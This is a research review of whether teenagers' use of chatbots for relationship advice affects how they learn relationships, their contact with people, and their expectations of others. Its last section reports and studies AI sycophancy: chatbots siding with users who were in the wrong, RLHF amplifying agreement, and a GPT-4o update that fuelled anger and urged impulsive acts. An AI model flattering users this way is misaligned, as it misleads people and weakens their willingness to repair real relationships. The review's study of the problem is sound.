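The Arizona State researchers argue that teenagers learn to handle relationships mainly by having them, so better advice from chatbots would not satisfy them. Developmental research gives this idea fair support. Psychologists have linked how teenagers treat friends and partners to how they get on years later, but most of the links are modest, and they concern the quality of teenagers' relationships more than the amount of practice they get.

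### Learning from a quarrel

Furman, McDunn and Young (2008) point out that either person can end a friendship or romance, whereas family members are tied to each other at least until the children grow up. Relationships with peers therefore involve more give and take, and teenagers have to learn it to keep their friends and partners. A boy who is rude to his mother will still get dinner, but a friend he is rude to can sit somewhere else at lunch. Relationships with peers also arouse strong feelings, which teenagers can learn to master by facing them.

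Romantic relationships are even harder to handle. In *Patterns of interaction in adolescent romantic relationships*, Furman and Shomaker (2008) observed 32 adolescents with a romantic partner, a close friend and their mother, and found more conflict with the partner than with the friend. In *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) report that about half of 15-year-olds and more than 70% of 18-year-olds have had some romantic involvement. They add that teenagers usually want a partner before they have the skills to handle a relationship, and that these skills often develop only through repeated experience.

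Ha's description of filmed couples, from the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel, suggests how teenagers might learn by handling relationships themselves. Suppose a boy tells his girlfriend that he doesn't want her talking to a certain classmate. She has done nothing wrong, so she asks what he means. When his demand fails, he admits that he felt ignored at a party. She takes this better, and the quarrel ends. One such exchange probably teaches him very little. But if explaining himself works better than giving orders in a dozen quarrels, he may start to explain himself first, and she may find that she can object without losing him.

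The same process can also teach them worse habits. If she gives in as soon as he raises his voice, he gets what he wanted and she gets some peace, so both are more likely to do the same next time. This is the central idea of coercion theory, which psychologists first developed to explain how parents and aggressive children train each other to escalate.

Mitnick and her colleagues looked for this pattern in 209 couples aged 14 to 18 from the New York area. They filmed the couples discussing real disagreements and working on frustrating puzzles, coded their behavior in five-second intervals, and checked how often one partner backed down just after the other turned hostile. Teenagers whose partners tended to back down had been slightly more verbally and physically aggressive toward them over the past year. The pattern accounted for only about 2% of the differences in aggression. The researchers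 also measured everything at one time, so the partners may have learned to back down because of earlier aggression.

Teenagers who handle quarrels themselves learn whatever works at the time, whether that is patience or shouting. A teenager who takes a quarrel to a chatbot may therefore miss learning a good habit or a bad one.

### Filming couples in Dutch schools

Much of Ha's early evidence comes from 80 heterosexual couples in the Netherlands, aged about 15 and a half on average. In *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* (Ha, Overbeek and colleagues, 2013), each partner privately chose a subject of conflict from a list of eight. Girls most often chose cheating with or kissing someone else, boys most often chose taking their girlfriend to parties, and 16% of each group chose jealousy.

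The couples then talked in front of a camera in a private room at school. They warmed up by deciding how to spend a million euros and planning a party. They discussed the boy's subject and the girl's subject for four and a half minutes each, then finished by talking about happy memories. Trained observers sorted the emotions each teenager showed into ten categories, including contempt, humor and affection.

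Ha told the panel that couples handled jealousy very differently. Some denied feeling any, others went straight to accusations, and a few said they sometimes got jealous but talked about it. Neither resolving a conflict nor cheering up afterwards predicted which couples would stay together over the next three years, although the researchers had expected couples who handled conflict well to last longer. By the end of that period, 85% of the couples had split up. Boys who showed more positive emotion after the knock were less likely to go through a break-up, but this result missed the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for running many tests.

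The researchers suggest that teenagers date for company, fun and attraction more than for a shared future, so their skill at settling arguments doesn't yet decide whether they stay together. This doesn't rule out relational learning, since a 16-year-old can learn a lot from a relationship that ends. But if conflict skills matter, they must have some benefit other than keeping teenage couples together.

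What teenagers learn by handling relationships themselves might be reflected in their mental health. In *The Blues of Adolescent Romance*, Ha, Dishion and colleagues (2014) followed teenage couples for two years and measured their symptoms of depression at the start and end. Girls who showed longer spells of anger, contempt, sadness and similar emotions during the study's conflict discussions had more symptoms two years later, and so did their boyfriends. A girl whose negative spells were one standard deviation longer than average would be expected to have about a third of a standard deviation more symptoms (0.32), as would her boyfriend (0.36). These estimates allowed for initial depression, age and satisfaction with the relationship. Boys' own negative emotions did not predict later symptoms, although the difference between boys and girls was not statistically significant.

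So far this fits the warning, but another result does not. Teenagers who showed humor, affection, interest or joy for longer while discussing a conflict also had more symptoms of depression later, with effects of 0.22 for boys and 0.23 for girls. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that conflict with a partner may greatly strain a teenager's self-control, and that strong emotion, whether positive or negative, is a sign of that strain. If so, the films show which teenagers found arguing hard, but not necessarily whether they were learning from it.

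A supplementary analysis in the same paper comes closer to measuring how much practice the teenagers had. Boys who had been in more relationships before the study, or had started dating younger, had more symptoms of depression two years later (effects of 0.21 and 0.24). The researchers found no such link among girls. Boys who were already unhappy may have started early and moved quickly from one girlfriend to the next, so this doesn't show that dating harmed them. But if more experience were protective in itself, one would expect the boys with more of it to have fewer symptoms.

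Ha later filmed a more diverse group of 91 couples aged 13 to 18, again discussing conflict and jealousy. In *When conflict escalates into intimate partner violence*, Ha, Kim and McGill (2019) found no support for the idea that coercion turns ordinary quarrels into serious conflict and violence. Instead, couples who stopped being positive toward each other sooner during a disagreement had more conflict and violence later, according to the girls. The researchers concluded that "classic coercive dynamics may not apply" to teenage couples, which is hard to reconcile with the "classic coercive cycle" that Ha described at the panel seven years later.

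Mitnick and her colleagues did find some coercion, though not much. Ha found that warmth during an argument went with less violence in one study but more depression in the other. Psychologists evidently have not yet settled what a teenage couple should be learning when they argue.

### From friends at 16 to partners at 21

Studies that follow teenagers into adulthood are the best support for the developmental claim. *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality* summarizes several that lasted four to seven years. Teenagers who got more support from friends at 15 and 17 also got more support from their partners at 21. Those who resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 were more committed and less hostile in their relationships as young adults.

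These effects were weak to moderate. By convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3, which would account for about 9% of the differences between people. That is enough to matter across a population, but it would not reliably predict how any one teenager will turn out.

Bad habits that teenagers practice with friends also seem to last. In *The family and peer origins of coercion within adult romantic relationships* (2019), Ha and several colleagues traced a path that began with disruptive parenting in childhood. According to ASU News' *Bawdy talk among adolescents can begin a cascade* (2018), antisocial behavior led teenagers to friends who enjoyed "deviancy training", in which friends encourage each other's talk about breaking rules. This talk was linked to more coercion in their romantic relationships over a decade later.

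But something other than practice could explain much of this continuity. An easygoing girl will probably have pleasant friendships at 16 and a pleasant relationship at 21, whether or not the friendships taught her anything. Family could also explain some of it. Mitnick and her colleagues cite a study in which parents who argued badly on camera tended to have teenagers who argued badly with their own partners. Aggressive teenagers also tend to seek each other out, so their habits may partly cause the hostile relationships that seem to have produced them.

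Depression can damage relationships as well as result from them. As Ha and colleagues noted in 2014, Vujeva and Furman (2011) found that adolescents with more symptoms of depression had more conflict with partners and solved problems less constructively over the following five years. At the panel, Ha said that poor conflict resolution also predicts loneliness and anxiety. Her three studies of filmed couples tested break-ups, depression, conflict and violence, but not loneliness or anxiety.

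The evidence therefore makes it plausible that teenagers carry habits from one relationship into the next. It is much weaker on whether they would be worse off with somewhat less practice at handling relationships themselves. To find out, researchers would have to compare teenagers who have similar temperaments and families but differ in how many of their quarrels they sort out themselves.

### A partner that needs nothing

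If teenagers learn through give and take, a chatbot has a drawback. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compared chatbots with 50 years of psychological research on close relationships. By the definition they use, two people are close if they influence each other strongly and often, over a long time and across many kinds of activity.

Chatbots do fairly well on time spent together and length of the relationship. In one survey, 19 Replika users spent two to three hours a day with the chatbot, and in another, 92 users of companion chatbots had been in their current "relationship" for about six months on average. Chatbots do worse on variety of shared activities, because they can talk about cooking dinner or minding a child but can't do either. The influence is also lopsided, since a chatbot can change a person's mood and habits, while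 the person changes little more than what the chatbot says next.

The researchers also found that chatbots can do much of what close relationships do for people. Users often feel understood, get useful advice and comfort, and explore sides of themselves that they would hesitate to show anyone else. But chatbots have no needs of their own, so users have nobody to look after and never have to compromise or give something up for them. People benefit from making compromises and sacrifices for each other, and supporting someone else can be good for the person who gives the support.

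A chatbot also can't choose whom it likes. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people talked for 20 minutes with another person face to face, another person online, or a Replika chatbot. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. The researchers suspect that approval is more rewarding when the other person could have withheld it.

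A boy who is jealous of his girlfriend's classmates cannot be jealous of his chatbot's, because it has none. If he forbids it to do something, it can agree without giving anything up. He could ask it to play his girlfriend and object, and a good model would do this convincingly, but he can close the app when he gets tired of being contradicted. Some companion apps act needy to bring users back every day, which puts a demand on his time, but no one is hurt if he ignores it.

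Smith and colleagues thought technology would soon overcome some of the other limits they listed, such as poor memory and the lack of a body. A better memory would make a chatbot a more convincing companion, but the chatbot would still have nothing to lose in a quarrel.

Most of the studies reviewed used small samples of volunteers or people who had chosen to use companion chatbots. The analysis is also about chatbots as partners. It applies less to teenagers who only want advice about someone else, because that person, unlike a chatbot, has needs.

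### Rehearsing with a chatbot

People have always learned about relationships partly from older siblings, novels and advice columns. The Arizona State researchers seem to think some relationship skills can be taught, since they want schools to offer more relationship education. Mitnick and her colleagues seem to agree. They note that American programs such as Safe Dates already teach teenagers to resolve conflicts and notice when one is escalating, and they would like such programs to add small techniques for calming a quarrel together. If teenagers can use what they learn in a classroom in their own relationships, they can probably do the same, at least sometimes, with what they learn from a chatbot.

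Advice can also lead to practice that would not otherwise happen. Lee told the panel about a high school student who no longer knew how to make up with friends after an argument. The group chat would go silent because her friends had started another one without her, and then she would see a picture of them together with the caption "real ones only". A girl in that position gets no practice at repairing a friendship, and a chatbot that suggested a first sentence could help her start.

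Some young people say this works. When Lee's team asked how sorting out their feelings with AI had affected them, many said they felt clearer about their emotions or better prepared to talk about them with the people in their lives. Smith and colleagues cite interviews with Replika users, one of whom reported doing things that had once seemed frightening. These reports are encouraging, but they come from people who chose to use the chatbots, and nobody checked how their conversations with other people went.

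There is also good reason to doubt that rehearsal carries over completely to real conversations. Mitnick and her colleagues note that teenagers have limited ability to deliberately control their behavior when their emotions are strong. A boy might practice "I felt left out" with a chatbot until it sounds natural, then see his girlfriend laughing with someone else and shout at her anyway. Liemandt, who built an app for this kind of rehearsal, told the panel that being vulnerable with an AI doesn't teach the skill of being vulnerable with a person, because a person may think differently of you afterwards. She treats honesty with the AI as a first step. Rehearsal probably helps teenagers who don't know what to say more than those who struggle to stay calm enough to say it.

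Lee said it is still an open question whether asking a chatbot to interpret other people's signals builds young people's real-life skills or erodes them. Smith and colleagues write that the long-term effects of chatbots on social skills have not yet been documented.

Researchers could use Ha's method to test whether couples learn from rehearsing a conflict with a chatbot. They could randomly assign couples to rehearse their chosen conflict with a chatbot, talk it over with a friend, or read a page of advice before being filmed discussing it. Some months later, they could film every couple again, discussing a new subject without preparation. If the chatbot group still argued better than the others, they would have learned something from the rehearsal rather than just borrowed the chatbot's words for the first discussion.

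## Do chatbots replace contact with other people?

Chatbots probably replace a small amount of adults' contact with other people. When researchers cut ChatGPT users off from AI assistants for two weeks, the users saw slightly more people and felt slightly less lonely. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with teenagers. Surveys show that young people who use AI as a friend tend to be lonelier, but not why.

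### Which came first?

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a chatbot every evening and has few friends. This would be relational displacement if she started using the chatbot, then stopped answering her friends and lost them. But her friends may have dropped her first, and she turned to the chatbot because nobody else was replying. Or she may have lost her friends when her family moved to another town, which left her evenings empty. Her survey answers would look the same in all three cases, but taking the chatbot away would probably bring friends back only in the first.

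Some evidence suggests that weak relationships can come before chatbot use. In *I am here for you* (2025), Kim's experiment with parents and children aged 11 to 15, the young people who preferred the friend-like chatbot had weaker relationships with family and peers. They had only just read its replies, so this chatbot could not have weakened those relationships, though others they had used before might have.

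People were already talking to each other less before today's chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis by the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer of audio recordings from over 2,000 people aged 10 to 94. She found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 a year from 2005 to 2019, or 28% in all. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a teenager who talks less than her older sister did at the same age may be part of a longer trend.

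Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to have access to a chatbot or not. The two groups then include roughly equal numbers of lonely people and of people who have just moved.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 people, the control group, to do so for one day. They had the control group abstain for a day partly to reduce the number who dropped out of it, and partly so that the two groups would have more similar ideas of what the researchers hoped to find.

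A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants answered questions about loneliness and well-being before the experiment and four times during it. On most other days they reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone could use AI again, the gap among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey was 0.16 standard deviations, which would move that person to about the 44th percentile.

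The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10). In the daily reports, the differences in how many people they interacted with and how much time they spent socializing both grew over the two weeks, although the average difference in time spent socializing was not statistically significant.

Participants who gave up AI became a little less lonely, but the experiment detected no effect on their emotional state or general well-being. The Arizona State researchers ultimately warn of harm to mental health, which this experiment did not show, though two weeks is a short time for such harm to appear or fade.

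### Recipes, homework and other small requests

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, and relationships or personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in participants' conversations. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about relationship advice. It is much more relevant to the homework example from the Arizona State researchers' teenage advisers, in which a student asks AI a question they could have asked a classmate.

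Some participants similarly said that without AI, they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A woman who calls her mother about a recipe may stay on the phone for half an hour, talking mostly about other things. Ha told Arizona State University that such moments of connection are "little building blocks" of the skills teenagers need later.

But this kind of substitution seems to explain only part of the result. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, only 7.7% of the answers mentioned seeking help or company from people instead of AI. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or being more present in conversation (8.5%). About 42% reported little or no change, and roughly the same share reported an improvement. The question was general, so some people who had asked a colleague instead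 of ChatGPT may not have thought it worth mentioning.

In the experiment, participants who lost their AI assistants worked about as long as the control group and saw more people. If AI's main effect were to take over tedious work and leave people more time for each other, these participants should have worked longer and seen less of their friends. Homework may be different, since a teenager has to finish it with or without a chatbot, while an adult can leave some work for the following week.

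### How far to trust the result

Participants knew which group they were in. The researchers paid those who completed the two weeks an extra $80, compared with $5.71 for the control group's single day. Someone who has agreed to spend two weeks without AI may expect to feel closer to people, or may make a point of calling them. The findings on loneliness and social life relied entirely on participants' own reports, so the researchers cannot separate a real change from an expected one. The follow-up result is somewhat reassuring, because the task was over by then.

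The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference they found for loneliness was a third of that, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. In the control group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, although the result held up when the researchers adjusted for this. Nearly a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had used AI when they were not supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

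OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is unfavorable to the company.

Taking a technology away from people who rely on it is also different from never giving it to them. A man whose car is in the garage for two weeks will get lifts from his neighbors and talk to them on the way, but this doesn't prove he would have had more friends if he had never bought a car. A teenager who has grown up with chatbots may never have formed the habit of asking people for advice. Or she may have reasons to contact her friends that adults with jobs and children lack.

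### Following people for a year

Experiments last weeks, while the Arizona State warning is about years of growing up. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn covered a longer period in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveying more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported using chatbots for social purposes, including companionship and advice on life decisions, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

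People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. If both links are causal, loneliness and social use of chatbots could reinforce each other.

The second link appeared when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not become significantly less connected. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so technology would probably affect passing feelings of isolation first.

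That explanation is plausible, but explanations like it are easy to find after seeing the results, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The finding that loneliness leads people to chatbots held up on both measures, so at least some of the link between loneliness and chatbot use in ordinary surveys is not due to chatbots replacing contact with other people.

They also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that these did not lead to more chatbot use. This makes it less likely, at least for adults, that a move like that of the girl's family explains the link between loneliness and chatbot use, although plenty of other things could affect both.

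Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), several of whom also ran the deactivation experiment, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with other people in person. The link was modest, at about 0.15 standard deviations less time for each standard deviation more use. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

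This looks like displacement, and the researchers interpret it that way. But they asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the heavy users had cut down on seeing friends over the year or had seldom seen them to begin with. The study also lost 63% of its participants, which adds to the uncertainty even though the researchers corrected for it statistically. After accounting for later use and initial well-being, they found that heavy use at the start of the year did not directly predict lower well-being at the end.

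### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Researchers have also run the reverse of the deactivation experiment, assigning people to use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

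None of these conditions made a significant difference to loneliness, time with real people or dependence on the chatbot. An early version of the paper reported some benefits of voice and slightly more loneliness from personal conversations, but the researchers dropped both findings when they revised it. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. As with a survey, this doesn't show that the extra use caused those outcomes, because people may have talked longer because they were already lonely.

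In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with the chatbot Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a broad scale covering belonging and satisfaction with other people) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

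After one and two weeks, but not after three, the Replika users were more likely to say that they wanted company or someone to talk to. The chatbot may have reminded them of what they were missing, or made them keener to see people. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships with friends and family more. Their social health scores did not show this, so they may have been mistaken, or the scale may not have measured the kind of help they had in mind.

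Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with a random fellow student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a fellow student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Fortune (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which first-year students texted every day with a chatbot that the researchers had designed as an "ideal friend". The chatbot didn't harm the students, but a student who chose it over a classmate would have missed the larger drop in loneliness. Outside the trial, a classmate isn't always available, which is why lonely students turn to chatbots.

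In contrast, PsyPost reports a study in which students who interacted with Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a comparison group one, three and five months later. They also became more confident in their social abilities. A companion chatbot could increase contact if this confidence leads students to approach other people, but lower loneliness alone doesn't show that they saw anyone more often.

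### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that the researchers made different comparisons. Guingrich and Graziano's participants spent ten minutes alone either chatting with Replika or solving a crossword, so the chatbot took no more time away from other people than the puzzle did. Fang and colleagues compared different ways of using ChatGPT, so their study cannot show how ChatGPT affects people who would otherwise not use it. Zhao and colleagues took away a chatbot that people had used every day, often for years, and had built habits around. Participants with the oldest accounts had the largest drops in loneliness, while minutes of use per day made no difference. A chatbot may therefore have to become a habit before it replaces much contact with other people, and three or four weeks of a new daily task may be too short for a habit to form.

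Guingrich and Graziano's trial was also too small to detect an effect as slight as the one in the deactivation experiment. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Their result rules out a large effect from ten minutes of chatbot use a day, but is compatible with a drop or rise of 0.10 standard deviations. A three-week experiment on sycophancy likewise found no change in how much time people spent with others.

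What people use the chatbot for also matters. In another experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half of them used AI to prepare for it, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI was often more supportive than the real person, but this didn't make participants rate the real conversation any worse.

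That is the opposite of displacement, and it concerns the kind of conversation that the Arizona State researchers fear teenagers will avoid. Dunn thinks the main benefit was that people worked out how to begin. But participants in the study had been asked to think of a conversation they needed to have and to prepare for it. A boy who opens ChatGPT to complain about his girlfriend has no such instructions, and he may feel well enough afterwards that he doesn't raise the problem with her.

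### Evidence from teenagers and students

The Gallup survey covered 15- to 22-year-olds, a range that includes older teenagers. Gault reports that about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and that respondents considered these their strongest friendships. Online friendships mostly complemented the in-person ones rather than replacing them. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that new technology will replace in-person contact, but these online friendships were with other people, not chatbots.

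Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or substitutes for them. In their survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. The researchers say they do not know whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives or whether something else explains the pattern.

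They did find one circumstance that could explain both. Young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for how well they got on with their parents. A 16-year-old with no friends and no teacher or coach to confide in has more reason than most to ask a chatbot, and less human contact that the chatbot could replace.

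Time with a chatbot may also replace time spent scrolling rather than time with people. If a girl asks ChatGPT about a quarrel during an hour she would have spent on TikTok, she doesn't talk to people any less. In the same survey, 72% said they spent their time online scrolling through short videos and similar content, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they felt lonely.

Common Sense Media and the Digital Wellness Lab came closer to addressing displacement by asking whether teenagers had taken a serious matter to an AI instead of a person, or had also discussed it with a parent. But neither survey shows what the teenagers would have done without a chatbot.

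Drexel University describes research in which teenagers worried that their attachments to companion chatbots were affecting their lives offline. Teenagers can notice things about their daily lives that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot know what their lives would have been like without the chatbots.

No published study appears to have followed people under 18 and measured both their use of chatbots and their time with other people. The closest is *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026), which surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Hu asked how supported the students felt by chatbots and by people, which is different from how often they saw anyone, since a student can spend all day with her roommates and still feel unsupported by them.

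Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asked 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used a companion chatbot whether it had replaced offline contact. Xiao surveyed them only once, so the results depend on participants knowing why they see less of their friends, which is hard for people to judge about themselves.

Applying the adult results to teenagers involves some guesswork. Most teenagers spend hours a day at school with people their own age, whether or not they have a question to ask, so a chatbot has less chance to isolate them than it has to isolate an adult who works from home. It could more easily replace contact after school, when a teenager has to decide to message someone. Those messages may matter more at 15 than at 40, because a 40-year-old's friends have usually known her long enough to forgive a few weeks of silence.

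## Does an agreeable chatbot change what people expect of each other?

An agreeable chatbot probably does change what people expect of each other a little, at least among adults. In a three-week experiment, Americans who discussed personal problems with a chatbot that took their side were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to an impartial one, though they spent just as much time with others. This is the best evidence so far for maladaptive relational learning, the Arizona State researchers' idea that teenagers may come to expect a chatbot's constant approval from friends and partners. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with teenagers.

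### Why chatbots agree

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. Raters pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a separate program learns from these choices how to score new answers. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will tend to agree with its users.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more likely to side with the user. In its model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that rises exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose a boy asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, and an answer that sides with him gets twice the weight of one that doesn't. If the chatbot would have sided with him half the time before RLHF,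 it will do so two-thirds of the time afterwards. If it would have sided with him only 2% of the time, RLHF raises that to only about 4%. The training therefore has the most effect when the chatbot might have given either answer, which is often the case when someone asks who was right in a quarrel.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, along with several other changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it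 three days later.

However, ratings may not be the whole explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreement, often in cases where the user was right. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the collections differed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Raters recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values very slightly favored the less agreeable one.

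The researchers also found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that has stored a girl's earlier complaints about her best friend may therefore be more likely to side with her in their next quarrel.

Relationship questions seem especially likely to produce flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of personal guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Sometimes it agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when asked. People also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and it was more sycophantic when they argued.

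Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations. In tests that started from real conversations where earlier models had flattered the user, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company graded the tests with another Claude model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the problem seems at least partly fixable.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

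The best-known experiments on how flattery affects people are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

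The models also endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did on 3,027 general advice questions. But the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. A typical model gave 885 such answers and offered advice without a clear verdict on the rest.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum. Some read a reply that endorsed what they had done, and others read one that agreed with the forum's criticism. Those who read the endorsement felt more in the right. They were also less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other.

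In the third, more realistic experiment, each of 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. Participants whose chatbot endorsed them felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

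The effect may have been smaller because people know more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one and have already made up their minds. The effect is also harder to call bad. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, and a chatbot that talked them out of apologizing would not have harmed them.

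About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

A flattering reply influenced people as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. Participants who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more, but it didn't sway them more. Warnings don't seem to help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a flattering chatbot, some under a banner that warned of its sycophancy. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

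All of this concerns intentions. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologized to the people they had quarreled with.

### Three weeks of agreement

Someone can be stubborn about one quarrel without changing what they expect of friends in general. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the Arizona State idea, with five preregistered studies of 3,075 American adults. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One version affirmed whatever the user thought. A neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the researchers ran its replies through the model again to remove any validating language.

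The researchers first asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants wanted much more emotional support and reassurance about their worth from people than from AI, but about the same amount of practical advice from each.

Another 391 people each talked to one of the two chatbots about a problem. The sycophantic version scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and reassurance (d = 0.73), but not on practical advice. Participants in the first study had mainly wanted emotional support and reassurance from people.

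The researchers then had 592 people name a friend, relative or partner they would normally turn to, discuss their problem with a chatbot, and predict how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (d = 0.18). That would move someone from the 50th percentile of expected effort to about the 57th. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

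This is a small version of what the Arizona State researchers fear. A girl whose chatbot has just told her that her anger makes perfect sense may dread explaining it to her sister, who will interrupt and ask what she did first. But the study measured people's expectations before any such conversation, and the conversation itself might correct them.

The longest study included 1,364 people chosen to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They picked from 16 topics, most of them about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

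Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). Both groups reported spending about the same amount of time with other people. Those with the sycophantic chatbot still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group.

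The researchers think satisfaction dropped because participants compared the people in their lives with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by their chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the gap itself, so people who were unhappy with their friends for other reasons may also have rated the chatbot more generously.

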